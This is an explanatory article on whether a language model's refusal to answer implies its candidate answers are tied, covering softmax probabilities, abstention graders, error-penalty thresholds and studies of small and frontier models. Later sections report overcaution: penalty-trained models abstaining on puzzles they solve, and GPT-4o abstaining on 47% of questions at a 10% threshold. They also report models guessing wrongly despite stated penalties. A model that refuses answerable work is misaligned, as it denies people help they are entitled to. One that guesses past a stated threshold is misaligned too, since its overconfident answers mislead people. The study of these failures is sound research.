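# Does a Language Model's Refusal to Answer Mean Its Candidate Answers Are Tied?

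## What a tie and an abstention are in a language model's output

A language model abstains when its reply to a question commits to none of the possible answers. It might say "I don't know" or "I can't help with that", or discuss the possibilities without choosing one. Developers increasingly train models to abstain when they are unsure, because a wrong answer to a medical or legal question can do more harm than no answer. A model sometimes abstains because its two most probable answers are tied, meaning they have equal probability. But it can also abstain while strongly favouring one answer, or answer outright when its top two are tied.

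### From scores to answers

A language model is a program that reads text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. The pieces are tokens: words, fragments of words, digits, punctuation marks. For every token $t$ in its vocabulary the model produces a raw score, the logit $z_t$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

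Two tokens with equal logits have equal probabilities, and a token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

A decoding method then picks a token. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, so the same question should get the same reply every time. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get an answer on one run and an abstention on the next. Whoever runs the model can also divide all the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax step. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal, and a lower one shifts probability toward the token with the highest logit.

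The effect of temperature can be large. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had to divide the logits of OpenAI's GPT-4o by a temperature of 4.1 to make its probabilities on multiple-choice questions match how often it was right. That division turns a split of 97.5 to 2.5 into roughly 71 to 29. An exact tie stays a tie at any temperature because equal logits remain equal when divided by the same number, but every other split changes with the temperature.

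Most replies run to more than one token. The probability of a whole reply $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

That gives the probability of one string, but the same answer can be worded as several strings. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One of them asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. A model might give the correct answer as "Weghorst", "Wout Weghorst" or "It was Wout Weghorst". These three strings are one candidate answer, whose probability is the sum over all its wordings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition*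 that wordings such as "computer" and "PC" take probability from each other, so without this sum an answer with many wordings can rank below an answer with one.

Alternative wordings of an answer matter more when the two leading strings are close in probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that they cannot change which answer leads if all other strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two. Suppose "Wout Weghorst" has 0.55, "Virgil van Dijk" has 0.37 and everything else has 0.08. Even if every remaining string meant van Dijk, his total would be 0.45 and he would still trail. With 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, his total could reach 0.55 and put him ahead. A tie between two strings is weak evidence of a tie between answers, because the gap is zero, so the condition can never hold and any probability on other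 wordings could break the tie.

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this problem. Kumaran and colleagues numbered the options, made abstention option 5, and read the probabilities of the digits from the next-token distribution after the word "Answer:". For open questions, Wei and colleagues asked the same question 100 times at temperature 1 and counted how often each answer appeared. However, they grouped the replies by matching strings, which can still count different wordings of one answer separately.

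### Tied and abstaining are separate facts

Take a question with two candidate answers, A and B, and a model that may also abstain. The total probability of all abstaining replies is the abstention mass, $m$. Remove those replies, rescale what is left so that it sums to one, and the result is the conditional split:

$$q_A = \frac{P(A)}{1-m}, \qquad q_B = \frac{P(B)}{1-m}$$

The answer gap is the difference between the shares of the two leading candidates in the conditional split. A tie is an answer gap of zero. In practice, an investigator accepts a near tie, which is a gap no larger than a tolerance fixed in advance.

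The three distributions below are invented for illustration, and each treats A, B and abstaining as single tokens.

| Distribution | A | B | Abstain | Conditional split | Answer gap | Greedy reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied, abstains | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 50 / 50 | 0 | Abstention |
| Lopsided, abstains | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 97.5 / 2.5 | 0.95 | Abstention |
| Tied, answers | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 50 / 50 | 0 | A or B, as the software breaks the tie |

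An answer of "I don't know" doesn't show whether it came from the tied model or the lopsided one, which gives almost no probability to B. An answer of "A" doesn't rule out a tie either. A single sampled abstention could have come from any of the three models, because even the tied model that usually answers abstains one time in ten.

The tie reading is partly right, because a tie lowers the abstention mass $m$ needed for a model to abstain under greedy decoding, other things being equal. Greedy decoding produces an abstention when $m$ is larger than the probability of the leading answer. This requires $m$ above one third if two answers share the remaining probability equally, and above about 0.49 if one answer holds 97.5% of it. But ten equally likely answers lower the threshold further, to one eleventh. Under sampling, a tie has no such effect, because the model abstains with probability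 $m$ however the rest is divided.

### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

The answer gap compares A with B, but whether the model gives an answer at all depends on a comparison between answering and abstaining. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measure this second comparison directly. They divide the vocabulary into tokens that open an abstention and all other tokens, then subtract the highest logit in the first group from the highest logit in the second. The difference is the commit-abstain margin, and a positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. They computed it before the model had produced any output, for ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. On average, its sign matched whether the model then answered or abstained under greedy decoding in 97.6% of cases. At least for models of that size, the first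 token mostly determines whether the model answers.

For the invented distributions, the margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the best answer's probability to the abstention's. It is −0.29 for the tied model that abstains, −0.43 for the lopsided model that abstains and +1.50 for the tied model that answers. The two abstaining models have similar margins and the two tied models have quite different ones, as expected, because the margin doesn't compare A's probability with B's. In free text, the margin is even less informative about that comparison, because the strongest answering token may well be "The", which can begin "The scorer was Weghorst" and "The scorer was van Dijk" equally well.

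The margin also compares single tokens, not totals. In the tied distribution where the model abstains, A and B have probability 0.30 each and abstention has 0.40. Greedy decoding therefore abstains, even though answering has the higher total probability, 0.60.

Real measurements can be misread in the same way. For one experiment, Kumaran and colleagues picked out 25 trials in which Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, had answered correctly but given its answer only slightly more probability than abstaining. On average, the chosen answer had a probability of 0.29 and abstaining had 0.27, which is nearly a tie between answering and abstaining. The other three options shared about 0.44, so the runner-up answer could have averaged anything from 0.15, well behind the chosen answer, to 0.29, level with it.

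One can also compare the best answer's probability with a threshold above which the model answers and below which it abstains. Kumaran and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's implicit threshold at about 77% on their questions, under a prompt that urged caution. A model with such a threshold will usually abstain when its two candidate answers have probabilities of 70% and 30%, even though one is more than twice as probable as the other.

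### The forms abstention takes, and how graders code them

Probabilities are often out of reach, and then the wording of the reply is all there is to go on. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, survey the research on abstention and define it as the refusal to answer a query. They adopt from earlier work five things that an abstaining reply may do:

- state that the model cannot assist;
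- refute the query, for instance by rejecting its premise;
- set out several perspectives without preferring one;
- treat the query as risky and answer cautiously, with a disclaimer;
- decline to give a concrete answer for lack of knowledge or certainty.

Only a reply that sets out several perspectives looks like a tie, and one would expect the same kind of reply to a question of taste or politics. When a model's reply expresses uncertainty, its candidate answers may or may not be tied. A cautious answer with a disclaimer may not be an abstention in the sense that matters here, because it can commit to a candidate. Wen and colleagues call such cases partial abstention, as when a model declines to answer and then supposes what the answer might be. They score refusal on a scale from 0 to 1, but for ties it is better to ask only whether the reply settles on one candidate.

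Published abstention rates do not all use that test. Large evaluations usually have a second language model, the grader, sort the replies, and the grader's instructions vary between evaluations. The SimpleQA grader of Wei and colleagues marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A reply that contradicts the reference answer is marked incorrect even if the model hedges, so a reply that names the correct scorer, Weghorst, and adds that van Dijk scored too, "but I am not totally sure", counts as an error.

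In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 cleaner questions and ran the old grader ten times on each reply to see where its verdicts varied. Soft refusals and hedges were among the replies it graded inconsistently. Their revised rule depends on whether the model commits to an answer. When asked for the names of Barack Obama's children, a model that gives Malia and Sasha but says it is unsure is marked correct, while a model that offers three different pairs of names without choosing one is marked as not attempting the question. This coding is the closest to the one needed here, and it counts the reply that most resembles a tie as an abstention.

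Other papers define abstention differently. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026) puts uncertainty, vagueness and refusal under one label. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has its grader ignore hedging words and count even a random guess as an attempt. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports the share of unattempted questions as a "hedging rate" and adds a grade of "unknown", which records the grader's doubt rather than the model's. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a broad definition that includes caveats and partial answers. Graders also make mistakes. The one in *AbstentionBench* agreed with human labels on 88% of a test sample. It is therefore better to judge a single abstention by reading the reply than by relying on its grade.

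A model's stated reason for abstaining is poor evidence of its answer probabilities if that reason shifts with the training penalty for wrong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) compares 44 abstentions from models trained under different penalties. Most abstentions under low penalties suggested that the model could solve the problem with more time, while those under a high penalty more often presented the problem as truly difficult.

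Policy refusals may be easier to spot. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found no hedging in the coded refusals of any of 16 models. A hedge is therefore evidence that a response is not a policy refusal, though a flat "I can't answer that" is not enough to show that it is one.

### Causes other than a tie

Results from Haas and colleagues give some idea of how much abstention is unrelated to ties. GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite each got 10.2% of the 1,000 questions right, but GPT-5 Nano left 57.8% unattempted and the Gemini model only 16.0%. The more likely explanation is that the Gemini model guessed more readily, since only 12.1% of its attempts were right, compared with 24.2% for GPT-5 Nano. It is also possible that GPT-5 Nano had far more ties.

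Wen and colleagues group the reasons for abstaining under the query, the model's knowledge and human values, and each can lead a model to abstain when its candidate answers are not tied. For the query, Kirichenko and colleagues list questions that have no known answer, rest on a false premise, leave out a key detail or the asker's intention, or have an answer that depends on the person or may have changed since training. A model may also lack knowledge of a subject that its training data barely covered, which is why Madhusudhan, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, test abstention on both well-represented and under-represented subjects. The prompt can also cause abstention. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding "Unknown" to the options made models abstain on true-or-false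 questions they could otherwise answer.

These causes can act together, and they may overlap inside the model. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the three groups have distinct but partly shared internal representations in the two small models it examined.

For each possible cause, the table gives the observation that would be the strongest evidence for it or against a tie. When probability is spread over many answers, the top two can also be equally likely, but this case differs from a tie because their combined probability is low.

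| Possible cause | Observation that tells it from a tie |
|---|---|
| Tie between two answers | For reference: the conditional split is close to 50 / 50, with little left for any other answer |
| Probability spread over many answers | The two leading answers together hold only a small part of the conditional split, and repeated sampling brings up many different answers |
| High threshold | One answer clearly leads, and the model gives it when the instructions ask for less confidence |
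| Prompt wording | Without the "Unknown" option or the plea for caution, repeated samples mostly agree on one answer |
| Unfamiliar subject | The model also abstains on other questions about the subject, including ones with no close rival answer |
| Defective question | Supplying the missing detail or correcting the premise brings a committed answer |
| Refusal on policy grounds | The reply is flat and unhedged, and a harmless question of the same form and difficulty gets an answer |

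## What an abstention implies under a scoring rule

An abstention is easiest to interpret when the model follows a known rule for deciding whether to answer. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention and a negative score for an error. These scores determine the best policy for when to answer, but even when a model follows that policy, an abstention implies fairly little about the candidate answers. The models that researchers have tested depart from the policy, often badly, so in practice an abstention usually implies even less.

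### The reject rule

Let $p$ be the probability that the model's best answer is correct, and let an error cost $\lambda$ points. The expected score from answering is

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

Abstaining scores zero, so answering pays when $p$ is greater than $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. To put this break-even point at a chosen threshold $t$, the tester sets the penalty at $t/(1-t)$. The expected score from answering becomes

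$$p - \frac{t}{1-t}(1-p) = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds $t$. An error costs 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits this reject rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the tradeoff between recognition errors and rejections.

Tests that reward only accuracy don't penalize errors, so the threshold is zero and a guess never scores worse than an abstention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compared models that guess when uncertain to students facing hard exam questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argued that accuracy scores reward unwarranted guessing. Their remedy, as Moon describes it, is to state the scoring rule in the prompt in a slightly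 different form: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and $t$ for an abstention. The expected score from answering is then $p$, so the threshold is still $t$.

Moon points out that the penalty version in the 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.

The rule compares $t$ with the probability of being correct, which is not always the probability in the output distribution. The two agree only if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. For example, the temperature correction for GPT-4o lowers a raw 97.5% to about 71%. With a threshold of 0.75, a model would answer if it used the raw figure but abstain if it used the corrected one. The calculations below assume a calibrated model and exactly one correct answer among the candidates,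 so each candidate's share of the conditional split is its probability of being correct.

### What the rule leaves open

If a model that follows the rule abstains, this implies only that its leading candidate has a probability of at most $t$. With two candidates and a threshold of 0.75, A's probability can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, and the answer gap anything from 0 to 0.50. For two candidates, the gap is at most $2t-1$, so a threshold of 0.9 allows a split of 90 to 10.

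With two candidates and a threshold of one half, the model abstains only when the candidates are exactly tied, so an abstention does imply a tie. But the model gains nothing by abstaining, because guessing between two equal candidates also has an expected score of zero. The same holds for $K$ candidates at a threshold of $1/K$, where the model abstains only if all $K$ are equally probable. At a threshold below $1/K$ it never abstains, because the most probable candidate always has a probability of at least $1/K$.

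At any higher threshold, the top answer can lead by more when there are more candidates. With four candidates and a threshold of 0.75, the top answer can have a probability of 0.75 and the others about 0.08 each. The model can then abstain even though one answer is nine times as probable as any other.

How many abstentions come from near ties depends on how the model's splits are distributed. Suppose there are two candidates, every split is equally likely, and the tolerance is 0.10. The near ties are then the splits from 45/55 to 55/45, a tenth of the total. At a threshold of 0.75, the model abstains on every split from 25/75 to 75/25, which is half of the total, including all the near ties. So one abstention in five is a near tie. The splits need to be evenly spread only within the 25/75 to 75/25 range, because the model answers on all the others.

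With more candidates, the rule calls for abstention on many more splits. If all splits among $K$ candidates are equally likely and $t$ is at least one half, the share that calls for abstention is

$$1 - K(1-t)^{K-1}$$

If a split gives candidate A more than $t$, subtracting $t$ from A's share leaves a split of $1-t$ among the $K$ candidates. These splits therefore form a copy of the set of all splits, scaled by a factor of $1-t$ in each of its $K-1$ dimensions. There is one copy for each candidate, and the copies do not overlap because two candidates cannot both hold more than half. With four candidates and a threshold of 0.75, the copies together make up 6% of all splits, so the model abstains on the other 94%.

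By a similar calculation, the share of all splits with an answer gap of at most $g$ is $1-(1-g)^{K-1}$. For $g = 0.10$, this is 10% with two candidates and 27% with four. The table compares these shares with the share of near ties among abstentions.

| Threshold | Penalty for an error | Two candidates: splits that call for abstention | Two candidates: near ties among abstentions (10% of all splits) | Four candidates: splits that call for abstention | Four candidates: near ties among abstentions (27% of all splits) |
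|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | exact ties only | 100% | 50% | 53% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 50% | 20% | 94% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 80% | 12.5% | 99.6% | 27% |

With four candidates and a threshold of 0.75, an abstention raises the probability of a near tie from 27% to 29%. The increase is small because the model abstains on nearly every question. In some of those near ties, the probability is also spread over many answers.

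### How far one abstention should move an investigator

Few models apply a clean threshold, so a more general calculation is useful. It needs the share of questions that are near ties, $\pi$, the model's abstention rate on near ties, $a_T$, and its rate on all other questions, $a_R$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an abstention comes from a near tie:

$$P(\text{near tie} \mid \text{abstention}) = \frac{\pi a_T}{\pi a_T + (1-\pi) a_R}$$

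Suppose that 10% of questions are near ties and that the model abstains on 80% of those and 30% of the rest. It then abstains on 35% of all questions, and near ties account for 8 of those 35 percentage points. An abstention therefore raises the probability of a near tie from 10%, but still only to 23%. For an abstention to raise it to 50%, the model would have to abstain on near ties at nine times the rate it does on other questions.

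Suppose the prompt makes the model abstain on 95% of near ties, but also on 91% of all questions. If 10% of all questions are near ties, the probability of a near tie after an abstention is 0.095 divided by 0.91, or 10.4%, so the investigator learns almost nothing from the abstention.

The abstention rate on near ties is hard to know in advance, but it can't exceed 100%. The probability of a near tie after an abstention is therefore at most $\pi$, the prior probability of a near tie, divided by the overall abstention rate. If $\pi$ is 10%, that maximum is 50% for a model that abstains on 20% of questions and 11% for one that abstains on 91%. An investigator can estimate the overall rate by asking the model a batch of comparable questions with the same prompt. If the rate is very high, an abstention can raise the probability of a near tie only slightly above $\pi$.

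### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The figure of 91% comes from Moon's experiments. Moon tested 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training), three from each of four small open models: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. Moon gave them 1,000 short factual questions from two public sets, TriviaQA and PopQA, and used greedy decoding. The prompt told the models to abstain if their probability of being correct was below $t$, and said that an abstention would score $t$. On 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

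The table gives abstention rates on those 500 questions. Qwen3-14B is one of eight further models that Moon ran for comparison.

| Model and prompt | No threshold stated | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 checkpoints, without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Mean of 12 checkpoints, with the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B, without the added line | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
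| Qwen3-14B, with the added line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised mean abstention from 20% to 91%. It had a large effect even when the prompt contained no scoring rule. But with the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points. A model that followed the rule and had stable estimates of its own accuracy would not abstain less as the threshold rose.

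A ceiling effect probably doesn't fully explain the flat result with the added line. A rate of 93% does leave little room to rise, but four of the comparison models abstained on between 38% and 66% of questions with the line, and raising the threshold increased their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

Other changes of wording also had more effect than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the 12 checkpoints abstained on 24% of questions when the prompt expressed the rule as point penalties, and on 35% and 10% under two paraphrases of it. When the prompt gave no threshold but let them say "I don't know", they abstained on 55%. Moon can't tell whether the added "I abstain" line works by naming the abstention or by restricting the form of the reply, though a request for brevity alone lowered abstention to 9%. The effect resembles that of the "Unknown" option Ling and colleagues added to true-or-false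 questions.

Moon's accuracy figures show that an abstention under the added line reveals little about whether the model's answer would have been right. When told never to abstain, the checkpoints answered 47% of the 500 questions correctly on average. With the line at a threshold of 0.75, they chose to answer 9% of the questions, and the answers they had given to those questions when they couldn't abstain were right about 85% of the time. Their answers to the remaining questions were therefore right roughly 43% of the time. Knowing that a model abstained lowers the estimated chance that its answer is right by about four points, while knowing that it chose to answer raises the estimate from 47% to about 85%.

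### Decisions that no fixed belief explains

A model may take the threshold into account and still have a flat abstention rate. If its confidence is below 0.5 on nearly every question, it should abstain on nearly every question at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. With the added line, the final version of OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5, and its forced answers to those questions were right only 32% of the time. Moon accepts that most decisions in this format are consistent with very low confidence, though confidence that low would be a poor estimate of how often the models were right.

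The plain rule gives a sharper test. If a model follows it and its estimate of its own accuracy stays the same, it won't decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Moon checked this across five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99. On average the checkpoints broke the pattern on 13.5% of questions, and the final version of OLMo 3 did so on 40.1%. These reversals need not all be failures to apply the rule, because stating a higher threshold might change the model's confidence, and some could be noise. They still mean that an abstention under the plain rule at 0.75 doesn't prove that the model's confidence in its best answer was below 0.75.

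Sampling also makes a single abstention harder to interpret. Moon asked the final version of OLMo 3 100 questions five times each at temperature 1, with a stated threshold of 0.75. The model made the same decision all five times on only 45% of the questions. On the rest, it answered at least once and abstained at least once.

The models barely applied the threshold even when Moon gave them a probability that their answer was correct. For each of 50 questions, Moon showed the model its own answer with a probability between 20% and 95%, stated the rule, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the average score was 0.037.

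That score exaggerates the failure somewhat, because a model that responds gradually scores low even if it switches at the right point. But the switching points were also wrong. At thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the final version of OLMo 3 became more likely to answer than to abstain at probabilities of 0.55, 0.64 and 0.68. For Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, the model's own assessment of the answer also affected the choice about as much as the supplied probability did, so the test does not isolate the comparison with the threshold. When Moon removed the question and posed the choice in the abstract, the average score rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51.

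Two of the comparison models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond clearly to the supplied probability, with scores of 0.46 and 0.31. But with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention on ordinary questions by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. A model may be able to compare two numbers in a prompt without doing so when answering or abstaining.

### The grader's part in the result

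Some of these findings depend on what counts as an abstention. Moon's main grader, a language model, counted some replies as abstentions even though they didn't declare one in their first sentence. Under the plain rule at 0.75, these made up 7.7% of replies on average, while declared abstentions made up 12.7%. For OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, nearly all the abstentions were undeclared, so a second grader that only searched for phrases such as "I don't know" found almost none.

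The choice of grader changed the outcome of two of Moon's tests. One measured how much more often the checkpoints answered when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. The difference would be 100 percentage points for a model that acted on its stated confidence, but it averaged 6.2 points under the main grader and −3.2 under phrase matching. The main grader deserves more trust because it agreed with Moon's checked labels on 97.1% of 240 randomly chosen replies, against 83.8% for phrase matching. Under either grader, stated confidence was only very weakly linked to abstention.

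Moon also tested whether the models declined the right questions by comparing their abstentions with P(True), the probability that a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. For each checkpoint, Moon counted the correct answers lost to the model's own abstentions and the correct answers that would have been lost by declining the same number of questions with the lowest P(True). On average, the models' own abstentions lost 6.8 more correct answers per 100 abstentions, but the difference ranged from −29 to +19 across checkpoints, and two checks for answers that changed between prompts moved the average to 1.3 and 14.8. Moon repeated the comparison with the probability that a model gives to "Yes" when asked, before answering, whether it knows the answer. This was the other test whose outcome changed with the grader. Under the main grader, the models' own abstentions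 did not lose more correct answers than this signal would have. Under phrase matching, which found enough abstentions to score only four checkpoints, they lost 17.2 more per 100 abstentions. Moon treats both comparisons as fragile, which seems right.

### Frontier models

All of Moon's models have 32 billion parameters or fewer. Kalai and colleagues tested four much stronger models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, on the full SimpleQA set. Moon reports that all four abstained more as the threshold rose. This differs clearly from how the small models behaved, and it makes an abstention from the stronger models better evidence of low confidence.

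The four models still answered too often. Abstaining on every question would have scored zero, and all four scored below that at thresholds of both 0.75 and 0.9. At 0.9, where a wrong answer loses 9 points, their average scores per question ranged from −1.01 for Claude Opus 4.5 to −1.50 for Gemini 3 Pro. Even a score of −1.01 requires wrong answers on at least 11% of all questions. If these models abstain because of low confidence, they start doing so at a lower probability of being correct than the stated threshold, so an abstention at 0.9 would imply that the leading answer's probability is some way below 0.9. The scores alone don't show how far below.

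For comparison, Moon asked the four final small models the first 200 questions of SimpleQA Verified. None abstained detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75. OLMo 3 answered 24 questions at 0.75 and got them all wrong. The comparison is loose because the question sets and graders differed.

An earlier group of large models responded much less to stated penalties. *Honesty over Accuracy* tested 11 of them, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with penalties from 1 to 100 points. A penalty of 100 puts the threshold for answering at 99%. No model abstained on any of 1,273 medical questions at any penalty, and abstention on school arithmetic problems stayed close to zero. The exception was graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 4.9% with no stated penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. The SimpleQA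 questions were also hard, which may partly explain why the newer models responded more to penalties.

One of the rare abstentions on arithmetic came on a problem about a family that had adopted 7 kittens. One of their cats then had three times that number, and another had 12. The plain reading gives 7 + 21 + 12 = 40. With a stated penalty of 25 points, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning flagged the word "now" and the phrase about three times the number as possibly ambiguous, took the penalty into account, and ended in an abstention. At that penalty, the threshold for answering is 25/26, or about 96%. A model that gave 40 a probability of 95% should therefore abstain under this rule, even though all other answers together would have only 5%.

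Under a milder penalty of 5 points, DeepSeek-V3 did the reverse. In its reasoning, it described a salary problem as ambiguous and "I don't know" as the safest reply, but then gave a wrong number.

Models can also abstain far too readily. According to Moon's summary of the work by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o had an implicit threshold of about 77% under a cautious prompt, and it abstained on 47% of questions when told to use a threshold of 10%. If a question has four options and one is correct, a calibrated model gives its leading option a probability of at least 25%, so at a 10% threshold it should answer even if all four options are tied. Those abstentions therefore cannot be evidence of a tie under the stated rule.

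### Training with a penalty for errors

Training might set the threshold more reliably than a prompt does. *Honesty over Accuracy* proposes Reinforced Hesitation, a form of reinforcement learning that gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for an error. Across separate copies of a model trained with different penalties, raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers on competition mathematics problems from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from nearly zero to 34%.

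The reject rule's central implication is that the model's best answer has a probability of at most $t$ when it abstains. The results also allow a check on this. For each penalised model, the researchers took the problems on which it abstained in at least half of its 16 attempts and measured how often the copy trained with no penalty got them right.

| Training penalty | Threshold | Share of the 2,538 problems abstained on | Accuracy of the unpenalised copy on those problems |
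|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 67% | 8% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 13% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 91% | 35% | 75.2% |

The unpenalised copy was right on 88.5% of all the problems but less often on those where the penalised models abstained, so the abstentions do fall on harder problems. In every row, its accuracy on the abstained problems is also below the threshold, as it should be on average under the scoring rule. The abstentions therefore carry the information they should under that rule, if the unpenalised copy is a fair stand-in for what the penalised model would have answered. But in the last row, the copy gets three quarters of the abstained problems right, so the model trained with the highest penalty usually abstains on problems that a near-identical model can solve.

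Some of them clearly don't involve a tie. The researchers also trained models on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver has to work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. On one puzzle, the model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained in 71.9% of its attempts and gave the correct solution in the other 28.1%, so every answer it gave was correct. The same was true of two more puzzles, on which it abstained in 68.8% and 78.1% of attempts. The researchers picked these puzzles to illustrate over-caution, so they don't show how common such cases are, but they do show that a model can abstain most of the time without ever giving a rival answer. In one of the attempts, the model's reasoning followed the same path as a successful solution but stopped just short of the end. A model that reasons before answering can give up before it has any candidate answers to compare.

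The reasons the models gave are also evidence against ties. The researchers sorted the 44 abstentions, all on these puzzles, by the model's explanation. Going by their percentages, about 26 cited time or effort ("This is taking too long"), 10 said the puzzle was too hard, 6 followed a logical contradiction and 2 mentioned the number of cases to check. None of these categories describes a choice between two competing solutions. However, the prompt had told the models to say "I don't know" if a puzzle seemed too complex or contradictory, or if they couldn't finish within a length limit, so the explanations may simply repeat the prompt. The models also gave much the same explanations whether they avoided an error by abstaining or gave up on a problem that models trained with lower penalties often solved.

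A heavy penalty for wrong answers can make abstentions uninformative, because the model then abstains on nearly every question. On a set of medical questions, the model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained 99.6% of the time, because its 91% threshold was higher than the accuracy any of the medical models reached on the questions they answered. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on every puzzle.

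Training one model to adjust to whatever threshold the prompt states has proved harder. *Honesty over Accuracy* put the penalty in the prompt and varied it during training, but the model's abstention rate moved by only 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 for the separately trained copies. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 on prompts with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which it had not seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at 0.3 to 5% at 0.75. In both versions, though, adding the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share of questions answered at 0.75 to about 93%.

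The alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon had each checkpoint answer every question, obtained P(True) for each answer, converted it to a probability of being correct using questions with known answers, and withheld any answer whose probability was at or below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this procedure answered 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. If the conversion holds for the question at hand, an abstention means that the answer's probability of being correct was at or below the threshold. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the procedure let through so many wrong answers that abstaining on every question would have scored better.

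## Reading how probability is split among the candidate answers

An abstention alone leaves the split among the candidate answers almost open, so an investigator who suspects a tie has to measure it. The measurement takes five steps:

1. List the candidate answers and the wordings each might take.
2. Collect token probabilities or repeated replies, using the prompt and settings that produced the abstention.
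3. Group the replies by meaning, with all abstentions in one group.
4. Record the abstention mass and set that group aside.
5. Rescale the remaining groups to get the conditional split.

Suppose someone asks a model where a company was founded. It replies "Boston" with probability 0.30, "New York" with 0.25 and "NYC" with 0.20, and abstains with 0.25. "New York" and "NYC" are the same answer, so New York has a total of 0.45 and Boston has 0.30. Dividing both by 0.75, the probability that the model answers, gives a conditional split of 60 to 40 and an answer gap of 0.20. An investigator who didn't group the strings would see Boston ahead by 0.05 and wrongly report a near tie with Boston in the lead.

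How to collect the probabilities depends on the question and on access to the model. For a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the option letters are usually enough. For an open question, anyone who runs the model themselves can score each listed wording by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) point out in *Certain but not Probable?* that commercial services return probabilities along the reply the model produced, not for every possible reply. With these services, if the answers run to several tokens, the practical alternative is to ask the question many times and count how often each answer appears.

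Sampling also turns up candidates the investigator didn't think of. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a method called Self-Assessment, which groups sampled replies to an open question, presents the groups to the model as multiple-choice options, and reads the probability of each option. Because the multiple-choice version is a new prompt, the probability may be split differently than it was when the model originally abstained.

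### When few answers remain

The split is hard to estimate when the probability of abstaining is close to one. If a model abstains on 91% of runs, 100 runs yield about 9 answers, and it takes about 560 runs to get 50. If it abstains every time, the split is undefined because there are no answer probabilities to rescale.

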